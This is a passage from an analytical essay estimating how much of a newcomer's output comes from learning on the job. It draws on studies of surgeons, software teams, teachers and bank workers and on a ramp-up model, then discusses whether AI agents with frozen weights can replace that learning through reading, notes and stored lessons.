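In the 1990s, many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania worked as contractors at more than one hospital, while the nurses and anaesthetists they worked with each belonged to a single hospital. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) used records of more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Their work at different hospitals could therefore be compared within the same few months, whereas most studies of job changes compare a person's earlier work with their later work, when they have more general experience.

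The outcome was whether the patient died in hospital, adjusted for age and for conditions such as heart failure. One surgeon had an adjusted death rate of 0.7 percent at his main hospital and 3.6 percent at his other one. Huckman and Pisano chose him as a stark example, and the second hospital might simply have been worse. They therefore estimated how each patient's risk varied with the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, at that hospital and elsewhere. Leaving out a small term for whether the surgeon worked at several hospitals, the basic model is

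log-odds of death = patient factors − 0.0111 × operations here − 0.0007 × operations elsewhere

Eighteen more operations by a surgeon at the same hospital were associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, from an average of 1.8 percent. Ten more operations elsewhere were associated with a fall of only 0.01 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the earlier results of the surgeon and the hospital.

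Huckman and Pisano's *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), the published version, reports the same contrast in its abstract, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes. The abstract adds preliminary evidence that surgeons' familiarity with a hospital's assets may explain the contrast. Those assets include staff, working routines and equipment, so the study separates knowledge of the task from knowledge of the hospital and its staff, but it does not show how much depends on knowing the staff and how much on knowing the rest of the hospital.

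The 2003 figures are consistent with more skill carrying over than the headline result suggests. The estimate for operations elsewhere has a standard error of 0.0049, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.010 to +0.009. The lower end is almost as strong as the effect of operations at the same hospital. The difference between the two effects was significant at the 3 percent level, but only at the 13 percent level once Huckman and Pisano adjusted for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. They used that share as a proxy for the surgeon's influence, because a surgeon who brings in a lot of business may get the best nurses.

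Surgeons who worked at several hospitals did more operations than the others, 33 a quarter against 27. Their adjusted death rate was slightly higher, but not significantly so. They may also have taken different kinds of patients to different hospitals, and the adjustment covers only recorded conditions. The data also can't show whether surgeons learned to work with a particular team or were a good fit for it from the start.

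The model gives a rough estimate of how much patients' risk of death might rise when a surgeon moves. Suppose a surgeon who does 32 operations a quarter at one hospital, about the average, starts at another where he has done none. The odds of death rise by a factor of e^(0.0111 × 32), or 1.43, which takes a risk of 1.8 percent to about 2.5 percent. The number of survivors falls by less than 1 percent, so a starting share calculated from successful operations would be above 99 percent and would hide the roughly 40 percent rise in deaths. The calculation also applies the model to new arrivals, while the study followed surgeons already working at these hospitals.

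### Teams that have worked together before

Software teams can be used to study knowledge of colleagues while the employer stays the same. Huckman, Staats and Upton studied projects at an Indian software services company in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009). The strategy+business article *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams*, which summarises the 2007 working paper, identifies the company as Wipro and says the data covered 1,015 project teams.

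Teams performed better when their members had worked together on earlier projects. They also performed better when people had more experience in their role, such as managing a team. Individuals' general experience did not have the same positive effect. An experienced project manager who joins a new team can therefore bring useful role experience, but she and her new colleagues still lack the benefit of having worked together.

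*Unpacking Team Familiarity* analyzed three years of projects at a large Indian software services company and found that familiarity helped significantly more when people had gained it in the same location. A manager's past work with team members had different effects from the members' past work with each other. Perhaps people in the same office learn more about how their colleagues work than the project files record, though the study measured performance rather than what people knew.

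Familiarity may matter more when team members have different backgrounds. *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* (Huckman and Staats, 2009) links the combination of a changed task and greater differences in members' experience to worse performance. It also links familiarity to better performance in more diverse teams, though only in some cases.

Familiar teams may perform better partly because of who stays in them. Managers may reunite teams that did well, and people who disliked working together may avoid doing so again. The studies separate familiarity from role experience more clearly than from this selection, so they don't show that reuniting a team would always improve its work. The direction of an effect is also not enough to calculate a starting share.

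### Teachers who change grade or subject

A teacher who switches grades within a school stays in the same building with most of the same colleagues but has to learn a new curriculum. *How Do Teachers Improve?* (Ost, 2014) uses these switches to separate general teaching experience from experience with a particular grade. Both contributed to improvement, and recent experience in a grade helped more than older experience. The study covered about 500,000 North Carolina pupils in grades 3 to 5, according to *Frequently reassigning teachers limits their improvement*, a press release from Ost's university, UIC.

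In an earlier version of the work, Ost found that teachers who always repeated their grade improved 35 percent faster than teachers who never did, according to Cook and Mansfield's *Task-Specific Experience and Task-Specific Talent* (2013). If teachers who keep switching gain 100 points of skill, those who repeat gain 135 in the same time. About 74 percent of the repeaters' improvement (100/135) would therefore be general and would carry over to a new grade.

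Cook and Mansfield put the usual gain from long experience at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations of pupils' test scores. Losing 26 percent of that gain would lower scores by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations. Teachers typically gain about 0.05 in their first year, so changing grades might set an experienced teacher back by about half a year to a year of early improvement. These figures still do not give a starting share, because no test score corresponds to zero teaching output.

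Ost says in the UIC release that frequent reassignment has consequences similar to losing teachers, because it wastes their grade-specific skill. The 35 percent figure suggests a much smaller loss, because a reassigned teacher would keep about three quarters of the improvement, while a beginner hired to replace someone who left would have none.

Teachers who change grades may also differ from those who don't. *Grade-specific experience, grade reassignments, and teacher turnover* (Ost and Schiman, 2015) found that elementary teachers who taught the same grade in their first two years were about 20 percent more likely to stay than those who taught two grades. Among teachers with equal total experience, those with the least experience in their grade were the most likely to leave. Teachers who change grades repeatedly and are still teaching years later are therefore unusual.

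High-school teachers seem to lose more when they change subjects. Cook and Mansfield analysed North Carolina public high schools from 1997 to 2009, with 74,000 cases of a teacher changing subject. Suppose two teachers both teach honours chemistry in their first and third years, but in the second year one teaches basic chemistry and the other basic physics. If the one who taught basic chemistry improves more at teaching honours chemistry by the third year, the extra year of chemistry is a likely reason. Comparing their improvement removes any lasting difference in how well the two teach honours chemistry.

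Much of what teachers gained from experience was specific to the subject. Cook and Mansfield found no evidence that teachers gained from experience with a particular difficulty level. But lasting differences in talent were mostly general, so a good chemistry teacher would probably also be a good physics teacher after some time to learn the course.

The timing of a switch could distort these results in either direction. A school in decline may lose staff and force those who remain to teach unfamiliar subjects, which would make switching look more harmful than it is. A head teacher may avoid giving a new subject to someone who is ill or has a new baby, which would make switching look less harmful. Cook and Mansfield checked the effect of bad years at a school and judged it unlikely to be large, but their paper is a preliminary draft. Together with Ost's figure, their results suggest that people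 must relearn more when the new task differs more from the old one.

### When varied experience helps

Changing tasks also gives people experience they can use later. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) followed 111 workers for two and a half years as they processed home loan applications at a Japanese bank. The work had 17 stages, such as entering an applicant's details or requesting a credit report, and tasks took 2.7 minutes on average. Workers stayed in the same workplace and used the same computer system, so changing stages mainly changed what they needed to know about the task.

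Within a day, each task a worker completed at the same stage made the next one about 0.034 percent faster. Each task at another stage made it about 0.012 percent faster, so roughly a third of the short-term benefit carried over between stages. By the hundredth task of the day, a worker who had stayed at one stage would be 3.7 percent faster than average, and one who had divided the day equally among four stages would be 2.3 percent faster.

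Over many days, variety led to faster work than repetition did. The fitted curves imply that after 10,000 tasks, or about 100 working days, someone who rotated among four stages could work 23 percent faster than someone who always did the same one. Switching slowed people down at first, but practice at switching reduced the delay, up to a point.

Part of the 23 percent may come from workers staying interested rather than from transferable skill. At high levels of repetition, workers became slower as they did more of the same task, possibly because they were bored, and rotating between tasks could prevent that. The figure is also a projection from a model, not a comparison of two groups that actually worked in these ways.

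Selection is less of a concern at the bank than in most studies of job moves. The computer system assigned people to stages and moved them when a backlog built up, and workers could not request more variety. Staats and Gino also checked whether some workers consistently got more varied days than others and found no significant differences. But all the tasks involved handling data for the same product, so they were much more alike than most projects.

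Software maintenance is less repetitive. In two earlier studies that Staats and Gino discuss, fixing a bug took two and a half days on average. One of these, *A Matter of Balance*, analysed 5,711 maintenance tasks by 88 people and found that specialisation raised productivity, while variety had a mixed effect and too much of it could impede learning. The other, *Learning from Experience in Software Development* (Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa, 2007), examined learning by individuals, groups and larger units. Staats and Gino cite it in support of specialisation, particularly for people with little experience.

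These studies mainly concern knowledge of the task or the software, and managers may give the most varied work to developers who can already handle it. The studies offer less support than the bank data does for the idea that a broad background makes up for not knowing a particular system. A developer who has maintained ten payroll systems probably learns the eleventh faster than a specialist in one would, but someone who already maintains the eleventh still has an advantage.

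### A starting share for experienced newcomers

New employees' output records help set a range. New York's new taxi drivers, who could already drive, started at about 92 percent. The windshield installers and call-centre staff started at about 50 to 65 percent, but some of them were probably new to the trade. An experienced installer who changed employers should therefore usually start higher.

In software, METR's contractors needed about 80 extra minutes on each small task, which is another clue to how much an experienced newcomer must relearn. If that extra time stayed the same on larger tasks, a newcomer's speed relative to an established colleague would be t/(t + 80), where t is the colleague's time in minutes.

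| Work done before the newcomer has to get oriented again | Newcomer's relative speed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 43% |
| 4 hours | 75% |
| 8 hours | 86% |
| 40 hours | 97% |

The table extrapolates four measurements well beyond the tasks they came from, but it shows why one skilled developer could start at under half of a colleague's speed and another at nearly full speed. Someone who has to understand a new part of the system every hour is slowed down far more often than someone who works on the same part all week.

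The 50 to 90 percent range is a judgement based on these different kinds of evidence, and 70 percent is a reasonable working figure when little is known about the project. Both figures use the first week of real work as the baseline. Values near 90 percent suit standard work with a few local details to learn, while values near 50 percent suit old, poorly documented systems where most decisions depend on the project's history. A newcomer who gets only short, unrelated jobs in such a system could start even lower.

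## How much of the output of a project lasting weeks or months comes from learning during it?

If someone joins a project at 70 percent of full output, learning during the project probably accounts for about 8 percent of her output in the first month and about 18 percent over the first three months. If she starts at 40 percent, the figures are about 24 and 43 percent. These figures come from a simple model of ramp-up and apply only to work that a newcomer could finish with her first-day skills if she had more time. Employers' estimates suggest that new hires improve about as fast as the model assumes, though the average hire seems to start below 70 percent.

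### Adding up a ramp

The model measures a person's output as a fraction of what she will produce once she knows the project. She begins at the starting share s, and each week closes the same proportion of the gap that remains:

p(t) = 1 − (1 − s)e^(−t/k)

Here t is the number of weeks since she started, and the time constant k sets how fast she improves. With k = 8 weeks, she closes half the gap in five and a half weeks and 95 percent of it in 24 weeks. Most newcomers whose output was measured took two to eight months to make most of their gains, and 24 weeks is near the middle of that range.

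Her total output Q over a project of T weeks is the area under this curve, which splits into two integrals:

Q = ∫₀ᵀ 1 dt − (1 − s) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−t/k) dt

The first integral is T. The second is k(1 − e^(−T/k)), so

Q = T − (1 − s)k(1 − e^(−T/k))

A person who stayed at first-day speed would produce sT. Dividing Q by sT gives the learning multiplier:

M = [1 − (1 − s)(k/T)(1 − e^(−T/k))] / s

Suppose a museum hires someone to catalogue photographs for four weeks, and she starts at 40 percent of full speed (s = 0.4), with k = 8 weeks. She loses 0.6 × 8 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 1.89 weeks of full output, so she produces 2.11 weeks' worth. At her first-day speed she would have produced 1.6. The multiplier is 2.11/1.6, or 1.32, and the learning share is (2.11 − 1.6)/2.11, or 24 percent.

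The next table adds an experienced newcomer, who starts at 70 percent, and a slow ramp, in which k is 16 weeks. On the slow ramp, a newcomer takes 48 weeks to close 95 percent of the gap, about as long as developers took to level off on the large software project. Each cell gives the multiplier, then the learning share.

| Project length | s = 0.4, k = 8 | Experienced newcomer: s = 0.7, k = 8 | Slow ramp: s = 0.4, k = 16 |
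|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.09 (8%) | 1.03 (3%) | 1.05 (4%) |
| 4 weeks | 1.32 (24%) | 1.09 (8%) | 1.17 (15%) |
| 13 weeks | 1.76 (43%) | 1.22 (18%) | 1.47 (32%) |
| 26 weeks | 2.06 (51%) | 1.30 (23%) | 1.76 (43%) |
| 52 weeks | 2.27 (56%) | 1.36 (27%) | 2.06 (51%) |
| Ceiling (1/s) | 2.50 (60%) | 1.43 (30%) | 2.50 (60%) |

The slow learner's figures for 26 weeks match the faster learner's for 13 weeks, because the formula uses T and k only as the ratio T/k. Someone who learns half as fast needs a project twice as long to get the same multiplier.

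In the model, s is the speed at the first moment of work, but the museum's cataloguer already averages 44 percent of full output over her first week. If that week is the baseline instead, the share of her output that comes from learning falls from 24 to 17 percent for the four-week project, and from 43 to 38 percent for a 13-week one.

### Which input matters most

For a project much shorter than k, the multiplier is roughly

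M ≈ 1 + (1 − s)T / (2sk)

so halving k doubles the part of the multiplier above 1. For a project much longer than k, it is roughly

M ≈ 1/s − ((1 − s)/s)(k/T)

The term containing k shrinks as the project gets longer, and the starting share decides nearly everything.

The table below starts from the experienced newcomer and varies one input at a time. The starting share ranges from 50 to 90 percent, as estimated for experienced people who move, and k ranges from 4 to 16 weeks.

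| Project length | Learning share at s = 0.7, k = 8 | With s from 0.9 to 0.5 | With k from 16 to 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% | 1–6% | 1–5% |
| 4 weeks | 8% | 2–18% | 5–14% |
| 13 weeks | 18% | 5–34% | 12–23% |
| 26 weeks | 23% | 7–41% | 18–27% |
| 52 weeks | 27% | 9–46% | 23–28% |

The starting share affects the learning share more than ramp speed (k) does at every project length, though the two effects are close in the first weeks. After a year, a fourfold difference in k changes the learning share by 5 percentage points, while varying the starting share across its range changes it by 37.

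If both inputs are uncertain, the range is even wider. Learning could account for 1 to 27 percent of the output of a month's project, and 3 to 41 percent of a quarter's. Someone planning a project could narrow these ranges considerably by finding out how much people produced in their first week on similar projects.

### A power law needs a count of repetitions

An exponential may underestimate late gains, because a varied job can improve more like a power law. With the 80% curve from factory studies, the multiplier for N repetitions is

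M = N / (1 + 2^(−b) + 3^(−b) + … + N^(−b))

where b is about 0.32. The difficulty is choosing N. Suppose a charity hires someone to run its fundraising for 13 weeks. In that time she writes 13 weekly reports, works 65 days and answers 500 emails from donors.

| What counts as a repetition | N | Learning multiplier | Learning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| A weekly report | 13 | 1.70 | 41% |
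| A working day | 65 | 2.69 | 63% |
| An email | 500 | 5.06 | 80% |

She does the same work in every row. She writes 500 emails, but getting quicker at emails does little to help her with the weekly report, and none of the four counts describes the campaign as a whole.

The result also depends on how much of her earlier experience counts. If 100 days of a previous job were similar enough to carry over, learning during these 65 days accounts for 8 percent of her output over that time instead of 63 percent. Nobody can say with much confidence how many earlier days are similar enough, so the power law is of little use here unless the work consists of one repeated task.

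Measuring experience in time avoids having to count repetitions. By the logarithmic curve from the Dutch call centre, about 14 percent of output over the first three months comes from learning, and 23 percent over the first six, with first-month speed as the baseline. The share would be higher for full-time workers, or if the baseline were first-day speed.

### Employers' estimates of lost output

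Economists who study hiring have estimated how much output employers lose while newcomers ramp up. In the model, a newcomer who stays until fully productive loses a total of (1 − s)k weeks of full output. That is 2.4 weeks for the experienced newcomer, 4.8 for the one who starts at 40 percent, and 9.6 for the one who ramps up slowly.

*The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) uses a survey of 1,001 German firms that had hired skilled workers in the previous three years. On average, the firms said new hires took 3.8 months to adapt and were 42 percent less productive than established workers. Muehlemann and Pfeifer assumed that the gap started at 42 percent and closed in a straight line. They put the lost output at €1,975 per hire, or about 3.6 weeks of work at the average monthly wage of €2,365. This is between the 2.4 weeks lost by the experienced newcomer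 and the 4.8 weeks lost by someone who starts at 40 percent of full productivity.

The true loss could be larger, because the survey asked how much lower a newly hired worker's productivity was "on average" and did not mention the start. If some employers gave the average over the whole adaptation period, the straight-line calculation should not have halved their answers.

Swiss estimates are higher. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) puts the average cost of hiring a skilled worker at about 16 weeks of wages. Low initial productivity and formal training made up 53 percent of this, or 8.5 weeks. If courses account for the same share of these costs as in Germany, 36 percent, the lost output alone is about 5.4 weeks. An earlier Swiss estimate, in *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012), ranges from 10 to 17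 weeks of wages depending on firm size. It includes recruitment, so lost output must be well below those totals.

Part of the difference between Switzerland and Germany may come from how researchers asked the question. *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training* (Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues, 2024) explains that Swiss firms estimate the average shortfall over the whole adaptation period, while German firms estimate the shortfall at the beginning. The researchers therefore have to assume how the German shortfall shrinks over time. In the paper's example, a worker starts at 60 percent of full output and gains 10 points a month for four months. If output is constant within each month, the shortfalls are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which add up to one month of lost work. If output instead rises steadily from 60 to 100 percent over the four months, the loss is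 0.8 months.

The learning share can't be calculated from lost output alone, because it also depends on the starting share, s. Someone with s = 0.4 and k = 8 loses 4.8 weeks of output, and so does someone with s = 0.7 and k = 16. But over a 13-week project, the learning share is 43 percent for the first person and 12 percent for the second. Hiring costs include the output lost while someone is learning, whereas the learning share depends on how much less that person would produce if they never learned.

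The German survey reports both how far below full output new workers start and how long they take to reach it, which is enough for a rough calculation. The table compares the straight-line ramp with an exponential one that also starts at 58 percent of full output and loses the same total output.

| Project length | Learning share, straight-line ramp | Learning share, exponential ramp |
|---|---|---|
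| 4 weeks | 8% | 13% |
| 13 weeks | 22% | 27% |
| 26 weeks | 33% | 34% |

The exponential ramp has a k of about 8.3 weeks, close to the model's 8 weeks. The exponential puts the fastest learning at the start, so the shape of the ramp matters for a month-long project but hardly matters over half a year.

These averages cover very different firms, and the adaptation period has a standard deviation of 2.8 months, nearly as large as its mean. The period also depends on whom a firm can hire. *Beggars cannot be choosers* (Linckh, Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2024) found that German firms in tighter labour markets hired people of lower general ability relative to their existing staff. Where tightness was one standard deviation higher, the adaptation period was 10 percent longer and new hires had 12 percent more hours of informal training. A very capable newcomer may therefore ramp up faster than the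 average hire in these surveys.

### Productivity ratings over the first twelve weeks

The 1982 survey of American employers offers a more direct check, because its first two rating periods together last about as long as a quarter's project. *Employer Training and Skill Shortages* (Bishop, 1991) breaks the ratings down by occupation. The last column here shows how much of twelve weeks' output would be missing if output had stayed at its level in the first two weeks.

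| Occupation | Gain from weeks 1–2 to the next ten weeks | Further gain by the end of year two | Learning share over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 28% | 38% | 19% |
| Managerial | 32% | 33% | 21% |
| Sales, not retail | 50% | 56% | 29% |
| Retail sales | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Clerical | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| Blue-collar | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| Service | 28% | 17% | 19% |

This calculation treats employers' ratings as proportional to output, which they may not be, and misses whatever people learned in the first two weeks. With those reservations, the shares are much the same across very different jobs. They fall between the 18 percent for an experienced newcomer over 13 weeks and the 43 percent for someone who starts at 40 percent.

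If output at the end of year two counts as full output, the ratings imply that people worked at 43 to 67 percent of full output in their first two weeks. The best-fitting time constants run from about 6.5 weeks for service jobs to 12.5 for professional ones, so a k of 8 looks reasonable for ordinary jobs and perhaps a little fast for professional projects. A starting share of 70 percent is above the whole range. It still seems a fair working figure for experienced people who change projects, because the survey covered new hires of every kind, including some who had never done the job before.

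Employers also typically said that a person with the right schooling but no experience would need 11 weeks to become fully trained in a professional job. But professionals' ratings rose by another 38 percent after the first three months, so "fully trained" evidently meant able to do the job but still with much to learn. Treating those 11 weeks as the whole ramp-up would leave out more than half of the measured gain.

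### Colleagues' teaching time

The multiplier leaves out the time colleagues spend teaching the newcomer. In the Swiss estimate by Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, informal instruction by colleagues made up 26 percent of hiring costs, or about 4.2 weeks of a skilled worker's wages. Aepli and colleagues report a much higher cost for Germany. In 2017–18, firms that also trained apprentices put the disruption to existing staff at €5,044 per hire, about half of all hiring costs and equal to 8.5 weeks of a skilled worker's wages. The cost varied widely, with a standard deviation of €8,474. Managers' time is valued at managers' pay, so staff lost fewer hours than the 8.5 weeks suggests.

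Teaching can make learning look more or less valuable, depending on how much help a person who never learned would need. For example, colleagues might spend the equivalent of 4.2 weeks teaching the experienced newcomer during a 13-week project.

| | Own output (full weeks) | Colleagues' time (weeks) | Net output (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 11.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Non-learner who needs no teaching | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
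| Non-learner who needs the same teaching | 9.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

A non-learner who could manage 70 percent without help would leave the team better off than the learner does. Under these assumptions, learning would make up for the teaching only on a project longer than about 21 weeks. Firms teach newcomers anyway because most stay for years.

But someone at 70 percent in her first week is usually getting help to reach that level. If the non-learner needs as much help as the learner, the share of net output that comes from learning rises from 18 to 29 percent. The hiring surveys don't measure how much of the teaching helped with the day's work and how much prepared new hires for later weeks, so the net effect for a short project is uncertain.

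### Slower work and impossible work

The calculations so far leave out differences in quality, and newcomers also make more mistakes. Suppose a newcomer works at 70 percent of an established colleague's speed, but 20 percent of her work has to be redone from the beginning, compared with 5 percent of his. Her usable output is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent of his total output, while his is 95 percent, so her starting share is 59 percent. If her speed and error rate together improve with a k of 8 weeks, the learning share over 13 weeks is 26 percent, compared with 18 percent when only speed is counted. Neither figure includes the effect of mistakes that nobody finds until the project is over.

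The model also fixes full output at 1, as if the tasks stayed the same, although developers' tasks can keep getting harder for years. On a project of a few weeks, harder tasks affect who can do the work more than how much gets done. For example, a team may need somebody in week six who understands the system well enough to merge its two halves, and a person still at first-day level could not do that.

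Some of what people learn changes the plan. In the third week of a project, a museum cataloguer might notice that half of the photographs are duplicates of a set that another museum has already described. This would save her weeks of work, regardless of how fast she types. Someone who didn't notice might complete the original plan on schedule and waste half the effort. The value of such a discovery depends on when it comes and whether anyone acts on it, so a smooth curve of weekly output can't represent it.

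The multiplier fails if part of the project cannot be done at first-day skill. A multiplier of 1.22 implies that a non-learner needs nearly 16 weeks to do a learner's 13 weeks of work, which is right for cataloguing photographs one by one. But suppose the museum also wants each photograph dated, and the only clue is a change in the photographer's style that people notice after seeing hundreds of photographs. Someone who never gets past the first day's understanding will not be able to date them, however long they work. The multiplier for that part of the work is infinite, so averaging it with the rest gives no useful number.

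When a project includes tasks that a person with first-day skill could not complete even with unlimited time, measuring the effect of learning takes two figures. These are the fraction of tasks the person could complete, and how many times longer those tasks would take without learning. If nine tenths of a project is slower but the last tenth is impossible, a client who can use a partial catalogue still gets most of what she wanted, while a client who needs a working payroll system gets nothing, because an unfinished system cannot pay anyone.

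Human records can show how much slower newcomers are than established staff, but not how much of a project would be impossible for someone who never learned. Giving newcomers more time can't separate slow work from impossible work, because they also learn during that time. A newcomer who finally succeeds may be using skill she didn't have on the first day. METR's outside contractors were far slower than the maintainers, and most of their solutions were acceptable or nearly so, but they were learning the code during the extra minutes, so their results don't show whether they could have succeeded without learning.

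## How much of this learning can an agent with frozen weights replace?

An agent with frozen weights can probably replace most of what newcomers learn by reading, and part of what they learn from corrections. There is little evidence that it can replace the judgement people develop over hundreds of cases. How much an agent loses therefore depends on how much of a job's knowledge someone has written down. Software teams record nearly every change, but a video editor may never have written down how she can tell when an audience is getting bored.

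### Patel's editors and Amodei's codebase

Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that models lose a lot by not learning on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. The models could not improve this way because they retained nothing he told them after a session ended.

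He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written feedback. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads it and tries to play Charlie Parker's music straight away. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the feedback became.

The comparison suits a physical skill that someone learns from scratch, but agents already have a lot of skill from training. They are more like a professional saxophonist, who can read that the bandleader wants shorter solos and play shorter solos that evening.

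Patel's own experience with models is better evidence. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about the first four paragraphs, and he rewrote each paragraph himself. Its suggestions then became good, but it lost its feel for his style when the session ended. Anthropic's coding agent often undid optimisations that he and the agent had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reasons for them.

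A better summary would fix the programming problem, since one sentence could explain the optimisation. The loss of style is harder to fix, because Patel may not be able to say what makes a paragraph sound like him, and a model that can imitate him may still describe his style badly.

According to a reply below the essay, which links to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's account on X, people do not learn in a fundamentally different way from AI systems. On this view, people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and AI systems could do much the same through further training. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. The reply adds that for most useful tasks, something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding agents back.

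In February 2026, Patel put the problem to Anthropic's chief executive in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he saw about Anthropic's coding agent. He said a new engineer might need six months to understand a codebase, but the model could read it into its context window. He described learning in context as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job, but thought a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. Amodei's company sells the agent, and he gave no measurements of how well it understood a codebase.

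Patel answered that coding is unusual because the code itself serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it implies that reading can replace months of learning wherever the material exists. He expected a future video-editing agent to study earlier interviews, past edits and viewers' reactions, and to ask Patel and his staff questions.

The two men disagree about how many jobs have, or could have, enough written material for an agent, though neither disputed that such material helps. An edit history shows which passages an editor cut but rarely why, so an agent would have to guess the reasons or ask.

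By the time of the interview, Patel rated models at about 7 out of 10 for picking clips. If his two ratings are comparable, the models improved in eight months without learning anything from him, presumably because newer ones came out. A new model brings more general skill but no knowledge of his show.

### AI tools in code that people know well

Patel also cited a METR trial as a reason to doubt reports that coding models make people more productive. He said it showed that developers merged less code, but METR had measured the time they took per task. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), covered 246 real tasks that 16 developers did on open-source projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers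 believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 percent.

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so the trial compared people near the top of their learning curves with the same people using a tool that was new to the code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. One developer said the AI often behaved like a new contributor and made changes in the wrong place. Another said a particular line had to stay so the code would still work with older data, but the model lacked this kind of knowledge and it was very hard to provide.

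AI helped some of the developers with work that was unfamiliar to them. It pointed one to a helper function he hadn't known existed in his own project. Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too few tasks of each kind for firm comparisons, but the pattern is what we would expect if the tools replaced some of a newcomer's learning and little of an expert's.

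The projects were also too large for a model to read at once. They averaged 1.1 million lines of code, or 11 million tokens at a rough assumption of ten tokens a line, which would fill eleven of today's million-token context windows. An agent in such a project has to search for the relevant files, and can miss a rule that it has no reason to look for.

The 19 percent figure describes tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial, and 4 percent less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. The missing tasks are probably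 those where AI helps most, so the true time saving was probably larger.

Other estimates are much higher but rest on weaker methods. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven staff members. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of three times but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had misjudged the effect in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

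These studies don't show whether the agents had learned the projects, because the developers using them could supply knowledge the agents lacked. A developer can tell an agent which file matters and reject a change that breaks an unwritten rule. An agent that works alone for a month doesn't have that help.

### Fifty hours of reading

Amodei's comparison between tokens and days is easy to check. By a common rule of thumb, a token is three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read them, or 1.25 weeks of full-time work.

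Someone who spent a quarter of a 40-hour work week reading would get through 3.9 million words, or 5.2 million tokens, in six months. An agent would need more than five full context windows to hold it all, though much of it would be emails that nobody needs to read again.

An agent reads much faster than a new hire. Patel himself says that an AI system could go through all of a company's Slack messages and shared drive in minutes. By the end of its first morning, an agent could have looked at more of a project's documents than a new hire sees in a month.

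Notes take up little room by comparison. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of notes every working day would have 40,000 after four weeks, or 4 percent of a million-token window. Over a month, writing down the wrong things is a much bigger problem than running out of space.

However, 50 hours of reading about a job is different from 50 hours of doing it. Practice gives people fluency, among other things. Anglim's participants needed to practise a better way of editing text even after someone had explained it to them. Such practice may matter less for an agent, because a model writes about as fast in an unfamiliar program as in a familiar one. The agent may still waste steps, for example by searching five folders for a file that an experienced colleague would open at once, but a note of the file's location would prevent that.

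Practice also produces information that didn't exist before. The claims handler learns which garages pad their invoices by questioning invoices and seeing what happens. If nobody had questioned them before, she couldn't learn this by reading. An agent can find out the same way and write down the result, as long as it sees the result. If a garage's reply goes to another department, neither the handler nor the agent learns anything.

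The hardest thing to replace is judgement that people acquire from many examples. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a training process for every such task would cost more than it saved. People learn such tasks as they work, without anyone having to plan the training.

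A laboratory might avoid training the whole model by using *low-rank adaptation*, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original weights frozen. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, says this works for small updates but not for large new skills. The laboratory could also put a few dozen labelled slides in the context window, so that the model has examples to compare instead of a written description. Either way, someone has to choose the examples and check the answers, which a trainee biologist would partly do for herself.

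### Lessons kept between attempts

The bank tests by Tablan and colleagues show how much stored lessons can help and where they fail. Another language model simulated the customers, and the agents could search both about 700 policy documents and any stored rules. Reading the right documents was often not enough to complete these tasks. In earlier published results, the best models succeeded about 25 percent of the time when they had to find the documents themselves, and only about 40 percent of the time when given the documents they needed.

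Each stored rule had the form "when this happens, do that" and came with a question a future agent might ask to find it. An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid but could not claim to know the right action. After a correction, it also saw where its steps had differed from the correct ones. Software checks ensured that the rule preserved important values exactly.

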